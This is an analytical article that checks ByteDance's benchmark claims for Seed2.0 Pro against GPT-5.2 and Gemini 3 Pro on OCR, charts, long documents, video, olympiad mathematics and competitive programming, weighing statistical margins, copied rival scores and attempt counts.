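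The ranking changes when the same pages are photographed, because GPT-5.2's score drops by 22.6 points, while Seed2.0 Pro's drops by 6.1 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5.3. This test favors GPT-5.2 for clean digital files, but Seed2.0 Pro is probably a better choice than GPT-5.2 for reading a receipt photographed with a phone.

ByteDance did better on another test, Real5-OmniDocBench, though with a newer model, Seed2.1 Pro. The test uses the OmniDocBench 1.5 pages, scanned or photographed under five conditions. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) lists scores of 89.0 for Seed2.1 Pro, 89.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 78.7 for GPT-5.2. If Seed2.0 Pro performs similarly to its successor, ByteDance was right that it beats GPT-5.2 on these pages, but probably wrong that it beats Gemini 3 Pro.

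### Reading text in all kinds of images

OCRBench v2 covers a wider range of tasks. OCR, or optical character recognition, means converting images of text into machine-readable text. A model might have to transcribe a sign, mark where a word appears, extract the fields of a form, or answer a question that requires calculation. The test has 7,400 English and 2,600 Chinese examples.

The scorer averages the results within each type of task, then across the types in each language. ByteDance averaged the two languages, so Chinese counts for half of the total although it has only about a quarter of the examples. Types also count equally regardless of size, so in the English part, 200 examples of finding and transcribing words count as much as 1,600 examples of converting tables, formulas and other page elements.

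Seed2.0 Pro is 0.8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, roughly one standard error, so the two are practically level. Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 6.9 points. Seed2.0 Mini also beats GPT-5.2, with a score of 58.5.

OvisOCR3, a far smaller model that Alibaba built for documents, does about as well as the best of the three large models. Xia and colleagues report that it scores 65.9 in English and 61.3 in Chinese, an average of 63.6. It has 0.8 billion parameters, and large general models usually have hundreds of times as many. Alibaba ran this test on its own model, and its setup may differ from ByteDance's. Still, a company that only needs to digitize documents may not need any of the three large models.

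### Charts

In ChartQAPro, the model gets a chart, infographic or dashboard and a question about it. Some questions are hypothetical, such as what a total would be if one value doubled, and others can't be answered from the chart, which the model has to recognize. Seed2.0 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 3.6 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 2.2. The benchmark has just under 2,000 questions, so these leads are about 2.4 and 1.5 standard errors, and only the lead over GPT-5.2 is reasonably secure.

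CharXiv, the test based on scientific papers, has two kinds of questions. Descriptive questions are about what is directly visible in a chart, such as an axis label. Reasoning questions require combining several parts of the chart, for example to find which of two methods improves faster after a certain point.

On CharXiv's descriptive questions, all three models score between 93.5 and 94.4, so these questions no longer separate the best models. On the reasoning questions, Seed2.0 Pro is 1.6 points behind GPT-5.2 and 0.9 behind Gemini 3 Pro. Even the 1.6-point gap would reach two standard errors only with nearly 5,000 questions, about twice as many as CharXiv has. Seed2.0 Pro is therefore about as good as its rivals at reading charts, and there is no strong evidence that it is better or worse.

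Newer models score slightly higher. In ByteDance Seed's later results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 84.0 on the reasoning questions, GPT-5.4 82.6 and the April version of Lite 82.4.

### Long documents

ByteDance's strongest claims about documents concern long inputs. In its launch post, ByteDance Seed wrote that Seed2.0 "achieves industry-best results on DUDE, MMLongBench, and MMLongBench-Doc". In the model card, it called the model's "dominance in long-context understanding" a standout feature.

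The four tests in this group are rather different:

- DUDE has questions about documents of many kinds, most of them only a few pages long. Some questions have no answer in the document.
- MMLongBench mixes several tasks with long inputs of text and images, including finding one detail among many pictures and summarizing documents.
- LongDocURL has questions about reports and manuals that often run to dozens of pages. The model may have to understand a passage, calculate something or find where an item appears.
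- MMLongBench-Doc uses PDF files that average nearly 50 pages. Many answers require evidence from more than one page.

GPT-5.2 has a score on only one of the four benchmarks, DUDE, where it trails Seed2.0 Pro by 4.2 points. The "industry-best" claim for MMLongBench and MMLongBench-Doc therefore means only that Seed2.0 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro. The missing scores matter because GPT-5.2 does very well on some tests of long texts without images.

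The leads over Gemini 3 Pro are also small. On MMLongBench-Doc, which has just over 1,000 questions, the 1.9-point lead is less than one standard error. The 1.2-point lead on MMLongBench would need more than 10,000 questions to be reliable. The 2.7-point lead on LongDocURL is better supported, at about two standard errors, but ByteDance didn't claim first place there because its own Lite model scored 75.1. Seed2.0 Pro leads on all four tests, which makes a real advantage somewhat more likely, but "dominance" is too strong a word.

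*DocSEAM* (2026), a paper about a model for multi-page documents, reports the same Gemini 3 Pro scores as ByteDance on three of these tests: 70.1 on DUDE, 59.5 on MMLongBench-Doc and 72.0 on LongDocURL. Two separate runs would be very unlikely to agree exactly on all three, so the numbers probably have the same origin and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### How much better is it than Seed1.8?

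ByteDance said in the launch post that Seed2.0 is markedly better than Seed1.8 at handling unstructured information, and cited ChartQAPro and OmniDocBench. The ChartQAPro score rose by 8.2 points, which supports the claim, but the OmniDocBench error fell only from 0.106 to 0.099, about 7 percent.

Seed2.0 Pro's largest gains over Seed1.8 are on OCRBench v2 (9.9 points) and the CharXiv reasoning questions (9.1 points). Seed1.8 trailed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on both tests, and Seed2.0 Pro comes close to Gemini 3 Pro on each. On long documents, the gains range from 4.4 points on MMLongBench-Doc to 0.2 on LongDocURL. Seed2.0 Pro beats Gemini 3 Pro on LongDocURL and OmniDocBench, as Seed1.8 already did.

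For many document tasks, customers may not need Pro. Lite costs $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.53 per million output tokens, about a fifth of Pro's price. Lite scores within a point of Pro on ChartQAPro, OCRBench v2, both parts of CharXiv, DUDE and LongDocURL, and its OmniDocBench error is slightly higher, at 0.102. Pro is clearly ahead only on MMLongBench (by 4.0 points) and MMLongBench-Doc (by 6.3).

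## Video

ByteDance tested Seed2.0 Pro on 24 public video benchmarks and compared it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but not with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 doesn't accept video files, but it can take a video's frames as images. OpenAI published a score of 85.9 for GPT-5.2 on VideoMMMU, a test with questions about recorded lectures.

ByteDance could have included that score, since it copied Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6 on the same test from a published report. Seed2.0 Pro scored 86.9. VideoMMMU has 900 questions, according to *Watch, Remember, Reason*, a 2026 survey of video models. With that many questions, the standard error of the gap between two of these scores is about 1.6 points. The three models are therefore practically level on the one video test in ByteDance's table where all of them have a score.

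### From video to frames

Before a model processes a video, software takes still images from it, called frames, usually at regular intervals, and converts each one into tokens. Google's *Video understanding*, a guide for developers, gives a default of one frame per second for Gemini. At low resolution, each frame takes 66 tokens and each second of sound takes another 32, so an hour of video comes to about 350,000 tokens, compared with about a million at high resolution.

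The model can't see what happens between frames. Suppose a wheel with a white mark on its rim makes one full turn per second. At one frame per second, the mark is in the same place in every frame, so the wheel seems to stand still. At two frames per second, the mark jumps from one side to the other, so the wheel is clearly moving, but it could be turning either way. At five, the mark advances a fifth of a turn between frames, and the direction is obvious.

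ByteDance used two frames per second for its motion tests and five for Morse-500, a reasoning test that depends heavily on physical movement. It says it applied the same settings to every model, but it can't have done so for Gemini 3 Pro's MotionBench score, which it copied. It also seems to have reused most of Gemini 3 Pro's other scores, since 16 of the 18 that also appear in the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) are identical. The frame rates for the reused scores match only if ByteDance had already used the higher rates in those earlier tests.

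The number of video frames a model receives can greatly affect its score. Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series on their benchmark, *Video-MME-v2*, and its accuracy rose from 48.9 percent with up to 64 frames per video to 55.9 percent with up to 512. That seven-point gain is larger than most of the gaps between Seed2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in ByteDance's video table.

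### Knowledge, reasoning and motion

Seed2.0 Pro beats Gemini 3 Pro on 18 of the 23 video tests for which both have scores, ties on one and loses on four. Gemini 3 Flash is cheaper than Gemini 3 Pro but sometimes scores higher. Seed2.0 Pro beats the higher of the two Gemini scores on 17 tests, ties it on one and falls below it on five.

These are the results for knowledge, reasoning and motion (a star marks a copied score):

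| Test | Group | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMMMU | Knowledge | 86.9 | 87.6* | 82.7 | 74.4 |
| MMVU | Knowledge | 78.2 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 49.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Knowledge | 71.9 | 71.9 | 67.8 | – |
| VideoReasonBench | Reasoning | 77.8 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| Morse-500 | Reasoning | 37.4 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 55.4 |
| VideoHolmes | Reasoning | 67.4 | 64.2 | 65.5 | – |
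| Minerva | Reasoning | 66.5 | 65.0 | 62.4 | – |
| TVBench | Motion | 75.0 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 94.8 |
| ContPhy | Motion | 67.4 | 58.0 | 54.9 | – |
| TempCompass | Motion | 89.6 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 97.3 |
| EgoTempo | Motion | 71.8 | 65.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |
| MotionBench | Motion | 75.2 | 70.3* | 70.6 | – |
| TOMATO | Motion | 59.9 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 95.2 |

The standout result is on VideoReasonBench, where Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 18.3 points. This benchmark tests whether a model can track changes it cannot see. For example, a video might show the layout of a sliding-tile puzzle only at the start, followed by a series of moves. The model then has to work out where the tiles end up. Seed2.0 Pro scored 25 points higher than Seed1.8 and beat the human score.

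Size seems to matter a lot here. Seed2.0 Lite scored 64.2, but Mini scored only 40.5, well below Gemini 3 Pro. On image tests such as VLMsAreBiased and VisuLogic, by contrast, even Mini beat both rivals. A training quirk shared by all of ByteDance's models is therefore a less likely explanation here.

Morse-500 also tests reasoning, but the evidence there is weaker. With 500 questions, Seed2.0 Pro's 4.4-point lead is about 1.5 standard errors. People score 18 points higher than Seed2.0 Pro.

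Seed2.0 Pro beats the human score of 63.2 on EgoTempo, a test with first-person videos of everyday activities. ByteDance Seed's launch post highlighted that the model "surpasses human-level performance on EgoTempo", but this is less impressive than it sounds because Gemini 3 Pro, Seed1.8 and even Seed2.0 Mini also beat the human score. Such a low human score on everyday scenes suggests that some questions or stored answers are ambiguous. Seed2.0 Pro's 6.4-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro is more informative, at about two standard errors on 500 questions.

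TVBench shows more clearly how far the models trail people. Its questions depend on the order of events, so a model can't answer them from a single frame. Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 3.9 points, about three standard errors on roughly 2,500 questions, but trails people by nearly 20 points. On TOMATO, it trails people by 35 points and did no better than its predecessor.

ByteDance also tried a different prompt on TOMATO, called "Thinking with Tracking". It encourages the model to write down a box around the moving object in every frame, then use the path of the boxes to identify the type of motion. This raised Seed2.0 Pro's score from 59.9 to 65.3 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 60.8 to 64.0. ByteDance reported no result with this prompt for Gemini 3 Pro. The gains suggest that the models are better at locating a moving object than at judging its motion directly.

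### Several videos and live video

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossVid | Combining several videos | 60.3 | 53.0 | 57.3 | 89.2 |
| OVBench | Live video | 69.2 | 62.7 | 65.1 | – |
| OVOBench | Live video | 77.0 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 92.8 |
| LiveSports-3K | Sports | 78.0 | 74.5 | 77.5 | – |
| ODVBench | Driving | 72.5 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 91.4 |
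| ViSpeak | Visual references in live video | 78.5 | 89.0 | 79.0 | 96.0 |

CrossVid questions require evidence from more than one video. Seed2.0 Pro has a comfortable lead, but so did Seed1.8, and Seed2.0 Mini, which scored 58.6, also beat Gemini 3 Pro. People score far higher than any of these models.

The other five are streaming tests, which approximate a live feed. Typically, the model has to answer partway through the video, using only the footage shown so far. ByteDance cares about this because the Doubao app offers video calls. Seed2.0 Pro wins four of the five, and its largest lead is 8.9 points, on the driving test.

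Seed2.0 Pro's 10.5-point loss on ViSpeak is the largest in the video table. ByteDance describes the benchmark as a test of "real-time visual referring", which would include understanding what someone on camera is pointing at. Seed2.0 Pro also scored slightly below Seed1.8 and below the smaller Lite, which scored 84.0. This weakness matters for a video-call assistant, because callers are likely to hold up or point at things and ask what they are.

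### Does Seed2.0 lead on long videos?

In its launch post, ByteDance Seed claimed that in long-video scenarios Seed2.0 "outperforms other leading models across most evaluations". Its own table doesn't support this:

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 89.5 | 88.4* | 85.2 | 87.8 |
| LongVideoBench | 80.3 | 76.7 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| CGBench | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.3 | 62.4 |
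| VideoEval-Pro | 48.0 | 52.7 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| LVBench | 76.4 | – | – | 73.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro has scores on four of the five tests, and each model wins two. Gemini 3 Flash also splits the four tests evenly with Seed2.0 Pro. The claim works only if LVBench counts as a win, and there Seed2.0 Pro had no current competitor. (The *Seed1.8 Model Card* lists 73.5 for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Two of the four results are too close to call. On VideoMME, Seed2.0 Pro's 1.1-point lead is about 1.3 standard errors on 2,700 questions. ByteDance called its score a "breakthrough", but Seed1.8 scored only 1.7 points lower. The benchmark's videos range from less than two minutes to an hour, according to Epoch AI's *Video-MME* page, so it isn't purely a long-video test. On CGBench, the half-point gap is negligible, and the *Seed1.8 Model Card* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 64.5, which would put Seed2.0 Pro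 ahead.

Seed2.0 Pro has a clear lead only on LongVideoBench, and Gemini 3 Pro only on VideoEval-Pro. Each lead is a little over two standard errors, but ByteDance later reported 78.2 for Gemini 3 Pro on LongVideoBench, which would make Seed2.0 Pro's lead there inconclusive.

VideoEval-Pro takes many of its questions from older multiple-choice benchmarks, including VideoMME and LongVideoBench, but removes the answer options. Seed2.0 Pro leads on both of those benchmarks but trails on VideoEval-Pro, where models have to answer in their own words. This may be because it is better at eliminating wrong options than at finding the answer in the video. The questions aren't identical, so the comparison is only weak evidence for that, but the open-ended format is closer to how people ask about real videos.

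### Replaying part of a video

ByteDance gave the Seed2.0 models a tool called VideoCut for long videos and fast action. The model first views the whole video at a low frame rate and finds the part relevant to the question. It then calls the tool to replay that part at a higher frame rate.

Replaying a short segment at a higher frame rate gives the model more detail without adding many frames. LVBench videos average 68 minutes, or about 4,100 frames at one per second. Sampling the whole video at five per second would produce more than 20,000 frames, while replaying a 20-second segment at that rate adds only 100.

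| Test | Average length | Gemini 3 Pro | Seed1.8 | Seed1.8 with VideoCut | Seed2.0 Pro | Seed2.0 Pro with VideoCut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGBench | 27 minutes | 65.5 | 62.4 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| LVBench | 68 minutes | – | 73.0 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| ZeroVideo | 28 minutes | 14.3 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 27.9 |

VideoCut helped most on ZeroVideo, where it nearly doubled Seed2.0 Pro's score. ByteDance describes ZeroVideo as a set of difficult questions about real-world videos, some requiring several steps of reasoning and others requiring the model to recognize very fast movements. VideoCut can slow down the important part of a video, which should help with those questions. ByteDance cites papers for the other two tests but not for ZeroVideo, so ZeroVideo is probably an in-house benchmark.

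Gemini 3 Pro had no tool like VideoCut in these tests. Without VideoCut, the two models score about the same on ZeroVideo (14.5 and 14.3), so Seed2.0 Pro's 13.6-point lead with VideoCut comes almost entirely from the tool. Customers get VideoCut with the model, so they benefit from it, but the lead isn't evidence that Seed2.0 Pro understands videos better than Gemini 3 Pro.

The tool also matters more than the upgrade from Seed1.8. On all three tests, Seed1.8 with VideoCut beats Seed2.0 Pro without it.

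A tester could have built something similar for Gemini, because Google lets developers set the start, end and frame rate of a clip. Google has since automated this for several newer Flash models, which choose which parts of a video to view and change the frame rate as needed. Google calls this agentic video understanding and reports about 7 percent higher quality on long videos, with up to 88 percent fewer tokens.

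### Why does Gemini win on Video-MME v2?

ByteDance Seed's results page also lists a newer benchmark, Video-MME v2, on which Seed2.0 Pro scores 60.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 66.1. Both scores are marked with stars and match the figures from Fu and colleagues, who created the benchmark and ran the tests themselves.

Fu and colleagues built it because scores on the original were getting too high to be informative. It has 800 videos, averaging about ten minutes, with four questions each. Each question has eight options, so random guessing gets 12.5 percent right. The questions have three levels. The lowest covers finding and combining information, the middle covers changes over time, and the highest covers complex reasoning, such as explaining a plot twist.

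There are two ways of scoring the answers. ByteDance used average accuracy, the plain percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. Fu and colleagues prefer a group score that rewards consistency across the four questions about a video. In some groups, the questions test different sides of one skill, and a model with *N* correct answers gets

(*N*/4)².

Three correct answers out of four therefore earn 0.56 instead of 0.75. In other groups, the questions follow a chain of reasoning, and answers after the first mistake don't count.

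| Measure | Seed2.0 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, with sound or subtitles | 60.5 | 66.1 | 5.6 | 94.9 |
| Average accuracy, frames only | 53.1 | 56.8 | 3.7 | – |
| Group score, with sound or subtitles | 43.3 | 49.4 | 6.1 | 90.7 |
| Group score, frames only | 35.2 | 38.2 | 3.0 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro scores highest on all four measures, partly because it accepts audio. Fu and colleagues gave it the original soundtrack, while models that don't accept audio, such as February's Seed2.0 Pro, had to rely on subtitles. Subtitles contain the words but not the tone of voice, the music or most other sounds, and some of the questions are about these. Those questions are on the lowest level, where Gemini 3 Pro's lead in the group score is 9.6 points with sound and only 1.9 with frames alone.

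But sound can explain at most part of Gemini 3 Pro's lead, because the model is still 3.7 points ahead in accuracy when both models get only the frames. That lead would be three standard errors if all 3,200 questions were independent, but questions about the same video aren't, and in the worst case it is only 1.5 standard errors. The 5.6-point lead with sound or subtitles is more certain, at more than two standard errors even in the worst case.

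The original VideoMME also hadn't established a clear order to reverse, because Seed2.0 Pro's lead was small enough to be luck and ByteDance had copied the rival score. That version has been public since 2024, so models may have seen some of its videos or questions in training. For the new version, Fu and colleagues mostly used videos from 2025 or later, with nearly 40 percent published after October 2025. This makes memorization less likely for both models, though there is no evidence that memorization had helped ByteDance's model more than Google's.

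The test's design doesn't obviously favor Gemini. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to find and remove questions that a model could answer without watching the video, which probably lowered its score. They also had to compress its video frames because of limits on what Google's service accepts. But they also used Gemini 3 Pro to check the wording of questions, so they may have fixed more of the ones it misunderstood.

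GPT-5.2 has no result here, and the closest substitute is the older GPT-5's accuracy of 55.6 percent with subtitles. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 50 frames per video, or about one every 12 seconds, whereas Seed2.0 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro got one every second. GPT-5's score therefore probably understates what an OpenAI model could do with more frames.

ByteDance has since closed most of the gap with Google. The April version of Seed2.0 Lite, which accepts audio, scores 64.9 on Video-MME v2. On OmniVideoBench, which tests sound and images together, it scores 61.7, up from 44.5 for the February version and about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61.4. The update changed more than audio support. Lite's score also rose from 57.3 to 72.5 on TOMATO, where sound should be of little use, and fell from 64.2 to 59.4 on VideoReasonBench.

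## Competition mathematics and programming

ByteDance Seed wrote in its launch post that Seed2.0 Pro achieved gold-medal results in tests based on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). To get these results, the model checked and revised its own proofs for the olympiads and had up to eight tries per problem for the ICPC. ByteDance also published ordinary scores for text-only contests, on which Seed2.0 Pro is about level with GPT-5.2 in mathematics and behind it in programming.

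### Mathematics without extra help

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.2 | 97.5 | 93.3 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 30 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 30 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 30 |
| BeyondAIME | 86.5 | 86.0 | 83.0 | 100 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 89.3 | 86.6 | 83.3 | 400 |
| MathArena Apex, shortlist | 82.1 | 80.1 | 71.4 | 49 |
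| MathArena Apex | 20.3 | 18.2 | 24.5 | 12 |

In all eight tests, only the final answer counts. The AIME, an American contest for strong high school students, is especially easy to score because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT is a tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

GPT-5.2 leads in all four AIME and HMMT rows. But those contests have only 120 problems in total, and its lead over Seed2.0 Pro adds up to about four problems, or 1.7 standard errors. Scores this close to 100 leave little room to separate the models.

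AIME 2026 is the least likely of the four to have been in the models' training data. The contest took place in February 2026, after OpenAI and Google had released their models and days before ByteDance released Seed2.0 Pro. All three models scored lower on it than on AIME 2025, Seed2.0 Pro by 4.1 points and the others by less than two. Some of the 2025 problems may have been in the training data, but a drop of 4.1 points is little more than one problem.

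Seed2.0 Pro scores higher than both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on BeyondAIME, IMOAnswerBench and the Apex shortlist. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is equivalent to half a problem on BeyondAIME, which ByteDance built itself, and one problem on the Apex shortlist.

The main Apex set is much harder but very small. ByteDance's scores are consistent with 12 problems and 16 attempts at each, averaged over all 192 attempts. If so, Seed2.0 Pro succeeded 39 times, GPT-5.2 35 times and Gemini 3 Pro 47 times. The gap of eight successes between Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Pro could come from a single problem that Gemini 3 Pro solves half the time and Seed2.0 Pro never solves.

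ByteDance's Apex score for GPT-5.2 doesn't look unfairly low. *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025*, a page on the benchmark aggregator Wizwand, lists 13.54 for the model at high effort, nearly five points below ByteDance's figure. These differences look small next to the gains of newer models such as GPT-5.5, which had reached 80.21 on the same list by May 2026.

### Two different scores for IMOAnswerBench

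On IMOAnswerBench, which is large enough to be more informative, Seed2.0 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by about 2.5 standard errors but leads GPT-5.2 by only 1.2.

ByteDance Seed's model card ranks Seed2.0 Pro first on IMOAnswerBench in its main table, with 89.3 percent, but gives a much lower score near the end. The lower score appears in an example of an automated system in which language models analyze other models' test results. In that example, Seed2.0 Pro averaged 77.9 percent on a 400-problem test called IMO-Bench and came fourth of nine models. This is probably the same test, because IMOAnswerBench is the 400-problem part of IMO-Bench.

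Random variation can't plausibly account for the difference, because even counting only its best attempt at each problem, Seed2.0 Pro scored 87 percent in the automated analysis, below 89.3. ByteDance didn't explain the discrepancy, but it may have used an earlier version of the model, a lower reasoning effort or a different way of checking answers.

The order of the models changes too. When only the worst attempt at each problem counted, GPT-5.2 scored 81 percent and Seed2.0 Pro scored 66 percent. A model's average can't be lower than its worst-attempt score, so GPT-5.2 must have averaged at least 81, ahead of Seed2.0 Pro's 77.9. The small lead over GPT-5.2 in the main table is therefore poor evidence that Seed2.0 Pro is better at olympiad problems.

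In the analysis, Seed2.0 Pro solved about a fifth of the problems on some attempts but not on others. Many of its failures were on problems that require finding an extreme case or ruling out every possibility. It typically had the main idea but left a case unchecked.

### What does a rating of 3020 mean?

| Test | Seed2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (rating) | 3020 | 3148 | 2726 |
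| AetherCode | 60.6 | 73.8 | 57.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.8 | 87.7 | 90.7 |

The website Codeforces runs live programming contests and rates the people who enter them. Problems are rated on the same scale, and a player has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own. A rating of 2400 puts someone in the top 1 percent, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026). All three models have ratings well above 2400.

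The models didn't earn these ratings in live contests. ByteDance tested them on problems from June to December 2025 and cited two earlier projects for its method. One of them, CodeElo, estimates a rating from old contest results. *Solvita* (2026), a paper on a programming agent, describes a version of the procedure. The tester gives the model the problems from a past contest, scores its programs and inserts it into the human standings. If the model had rating *r*, the chance that a human with rating *R* would finish ahead of it would be

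1 / (1 + 10^((*r* − *R*)/400)).

The tester adds up these chances for all the human contestants and finds the value of *r* at which the total matches the number who finished ahead of the model. Suppose a contest had 100 players, all rated 2600, and the model would have finished behind ten of them. Each player's chance of beating it should then be 10 percent, which gives the model a rating of about 2980.

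By the same formula, GPT-5.2 would beat Seed2.0 Pro in about two contests out of three, and Seed2.0 Pro would beat Gemini 3 Pro in about five out of six.

The ratings are less reliable as a comparison with people. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, gives Gemini 3 Pro a rating of 2397, 329 points below ByteDance's figure. StepFun used 53 problems from Codeforces' easier second division, so its test may not distinguish well between very strong players. StepFun also warned that its ratings may not be directly comparable with those of human players.

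StepFun based its rating on up to eight attempts per problem. ByteDance marked its Codeforces row "no tool" but didn't state the number of attempts, so the 3020 rating may reflect more than one attempt per problem.

Contamination is probably less of a concern for Codeforces than for older tests, because its problems are recent. LiveCodeBench Pro, which ByteDance also cites, collects problems as soon as possible after each contest to reduce the risk of leaks, according to *CP-Agent* (2026).

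The other programming tests don't change the overall comparison much. Members of the Seed2.0 team helped create AetherCode, which uses problems from leading contests. GPT-5.2 still beats Seed2.0 Pro on it by 13.2 points, far too much to be luck on a test with several hundred problems. The two models are level on LiveCodeBench, where a misquoted score once made Seed2.0 Pro look far better than GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro leads there by 2.9 points, but the test would need about 900 problems for that lead to reach two standard errors.

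### Eight attempts at the ICPC

ByteDance tested Seed2.0 Pro on five ICPC contests from late 2025: the World Finals in Baku and regional contests in Xi'an, Chengdu, Wuhan and Shanghai. The model scored 73.02 percent, which is consistent with solving 46 of 63 problems. ByteDance said this was significantly better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and equivalent to gold in all five contests.

This is a Pass@8 score, with the contests' official tests deciding whether a program is correct. A model could reach about the same score with a much lower success rate on each attempt. If it had a 15 percent chance on every problem, it would solve

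1 − (1 − 0.15)^8 ≈ 0.73,

or 73 percent of them, within eight attempts.

Seed2.0 Pro's single-attempt score is probably much higher than that, because contest problems vary a lot in difficulty. It likely solves the easy ones nearly every time and never solves the hardest. Its single-attempt score would also be 73 percent if it had solved the same 46 problems on every attempt, and 9 percent if it had solved each of them only once. Its 60.6 on AetherCode, which has similar problems, suggests that the true figure is closer to the top of this range.

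Eight attempts may or may not be generous, depending on the comparison. In the real ICPC, three students share one computer for five hours. They can submit a program as often as they like and learn each time whether it passed. Each wrong submission on a problem they eventually solve adds 20 minutes to their total time, which breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems.

Seed2.0 Pro had some disadvantages compared with these teams. It received only the problem statement and an instruction to write the solution in C++. It couldn't run its code or learn why an attempt had failed. But it didn't have to divide five hours among a dozen problems, and ByteDance didn't describe any penalty for wrong submissions. The gold medals are a reasonable estimate of how many problems the model can solve compared with strong teams, but they aren't official results.

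Pass@8 is less relevant to a developer because a company requesting new software usually lacks the complete set of tests needed to identify the correct program among the eight, as the contest judge does.

The lead over GPT-5.2 is surprising because GPT-5.2 has the higher Codeforces rating and a much higher AetherCode score. The lead could be luck, since on 63 problems it would need to be about ten problems to reach two standard errors. It could also come from the use of Pass@8, which favors a model whose attempts vary, because extra attempts don't help a model that fails the same problems every time. Seed2.0 Pro was the less consistent of the two in ByteDance's analysis of IMO-Bench. The ICPC result therefore doesn't show that Seed2.0 Pro is the better programmer when each model gets one try.

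### Gold at the mathematical olympiads

Seed2.0 Pro scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO and 114 out of 126 on the 2025 CMO, olympiads that require full proofs and give few points for a correct answer alone. The Decoder noted that the model failed the sixth and last IMO problem, so it must have earned full marks on the other five.

ByteDance got these results with a loop. The model writes a proof, looks for flaws in it and revises it, then checks the new version. The approach comes from Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025). In their version, the instructions for the checking step tell the model to act only as a verifier and not to repair anything. It has to go through the proof step by step and sort any problems into two groups:

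- A critical error breaks the logic of the proof. For example, *A* > *B* and *C* > *D* don't imply that *A* − *C* > *B* − *D*.
- A justification gap is a step that may be true but that the proof doesn't adequately support.

When the verifier finds a critical error, it skips everything that depends on that error but still checks the independent parts. The model uses the resulting list of problems to decide what to fix in the next draft.

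Letting a model check its work in a loop is legitimate, but it takes more computing than a single answer, and ByteDance didn't report how many rounds it allowed. The score measures what Seed2.0 Pro can do with this procedure, which may be considerably more than a user gets by pasting in a problem once.

ByteDance didn't say who graded the final proofs. This is a serious omission for the IMO, because Seed2.0 Pro scored 35 points, the minimum for gold. If a stricter grader had taken off one point, the result would have been silver. The CMO result is safer because the model scored above the 87 points required for gold.

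Automatic grading can be fairly good. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, reports a correlation of 0.93 between an automatic grader and human judgments on a set of olympiad proofs. But it adds that automatic graders can be less accurate on proofs written by AI, and it treats expert human grading as the gold standard.

ByteDance also reported no results for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro with the same loop, so the medals can't show that Seed2.0 Pro is better than either. Both models probably could have won medals too, since the loop works with any model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) points out that Huang and Yang had already reached gold level with models publicly available in 2025. The IMO problems had also been public for about seven months when ByteDance released Seed2.0, so the model may have seen solutions to them.

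### From olympiads to research problems

ByteDance used a similar loop on two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and here it did say who checked the results: human experts verified both proofs. One problem concerns the distances between points in a plane. The other, number 1051 in an online collection, asks whether the sum

1/(*a*₁*a*₂) + 1/(*a*₂*a*₃) + 1/(*a*₃*a*₄) + …

is always irrational when the whole numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, … grow fast enough.

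Seed2.0 Pro's proof starts by assuming that the sum is a fraction with denominator *Q*. Multiplying the sum by the product *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₘ₊₁ turns its first *m* terms into whole numbers. The remaining terms must then add up to at least 1/*Q*. But the model showed that their total shrinks toward zero as *m* grows, which is a contradiction, so the sum can't be a fraction.

These proofs are better evidence of mathematical ability than the IMO medal, because experts checked them. But two successes are weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, since ByteDance didn't report how many other problems it tried.

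### Proofs that a computer can check

ByteDance's specialized system Seed-Prover 1.5 also translated the proof of problem 1051 into Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so people don't have to grade it.

ByteDance tested this skill more systematically on Putnam-200, a random sample of 200 problems from a larger set based on the Putnam, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. The model gets a problem stated in Lean and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. It can run Lean and Python, search for useful theorems and revise the proof after an error. The score is Pass@8, and each of the eight attempts can include many rounds of tool use and revision.

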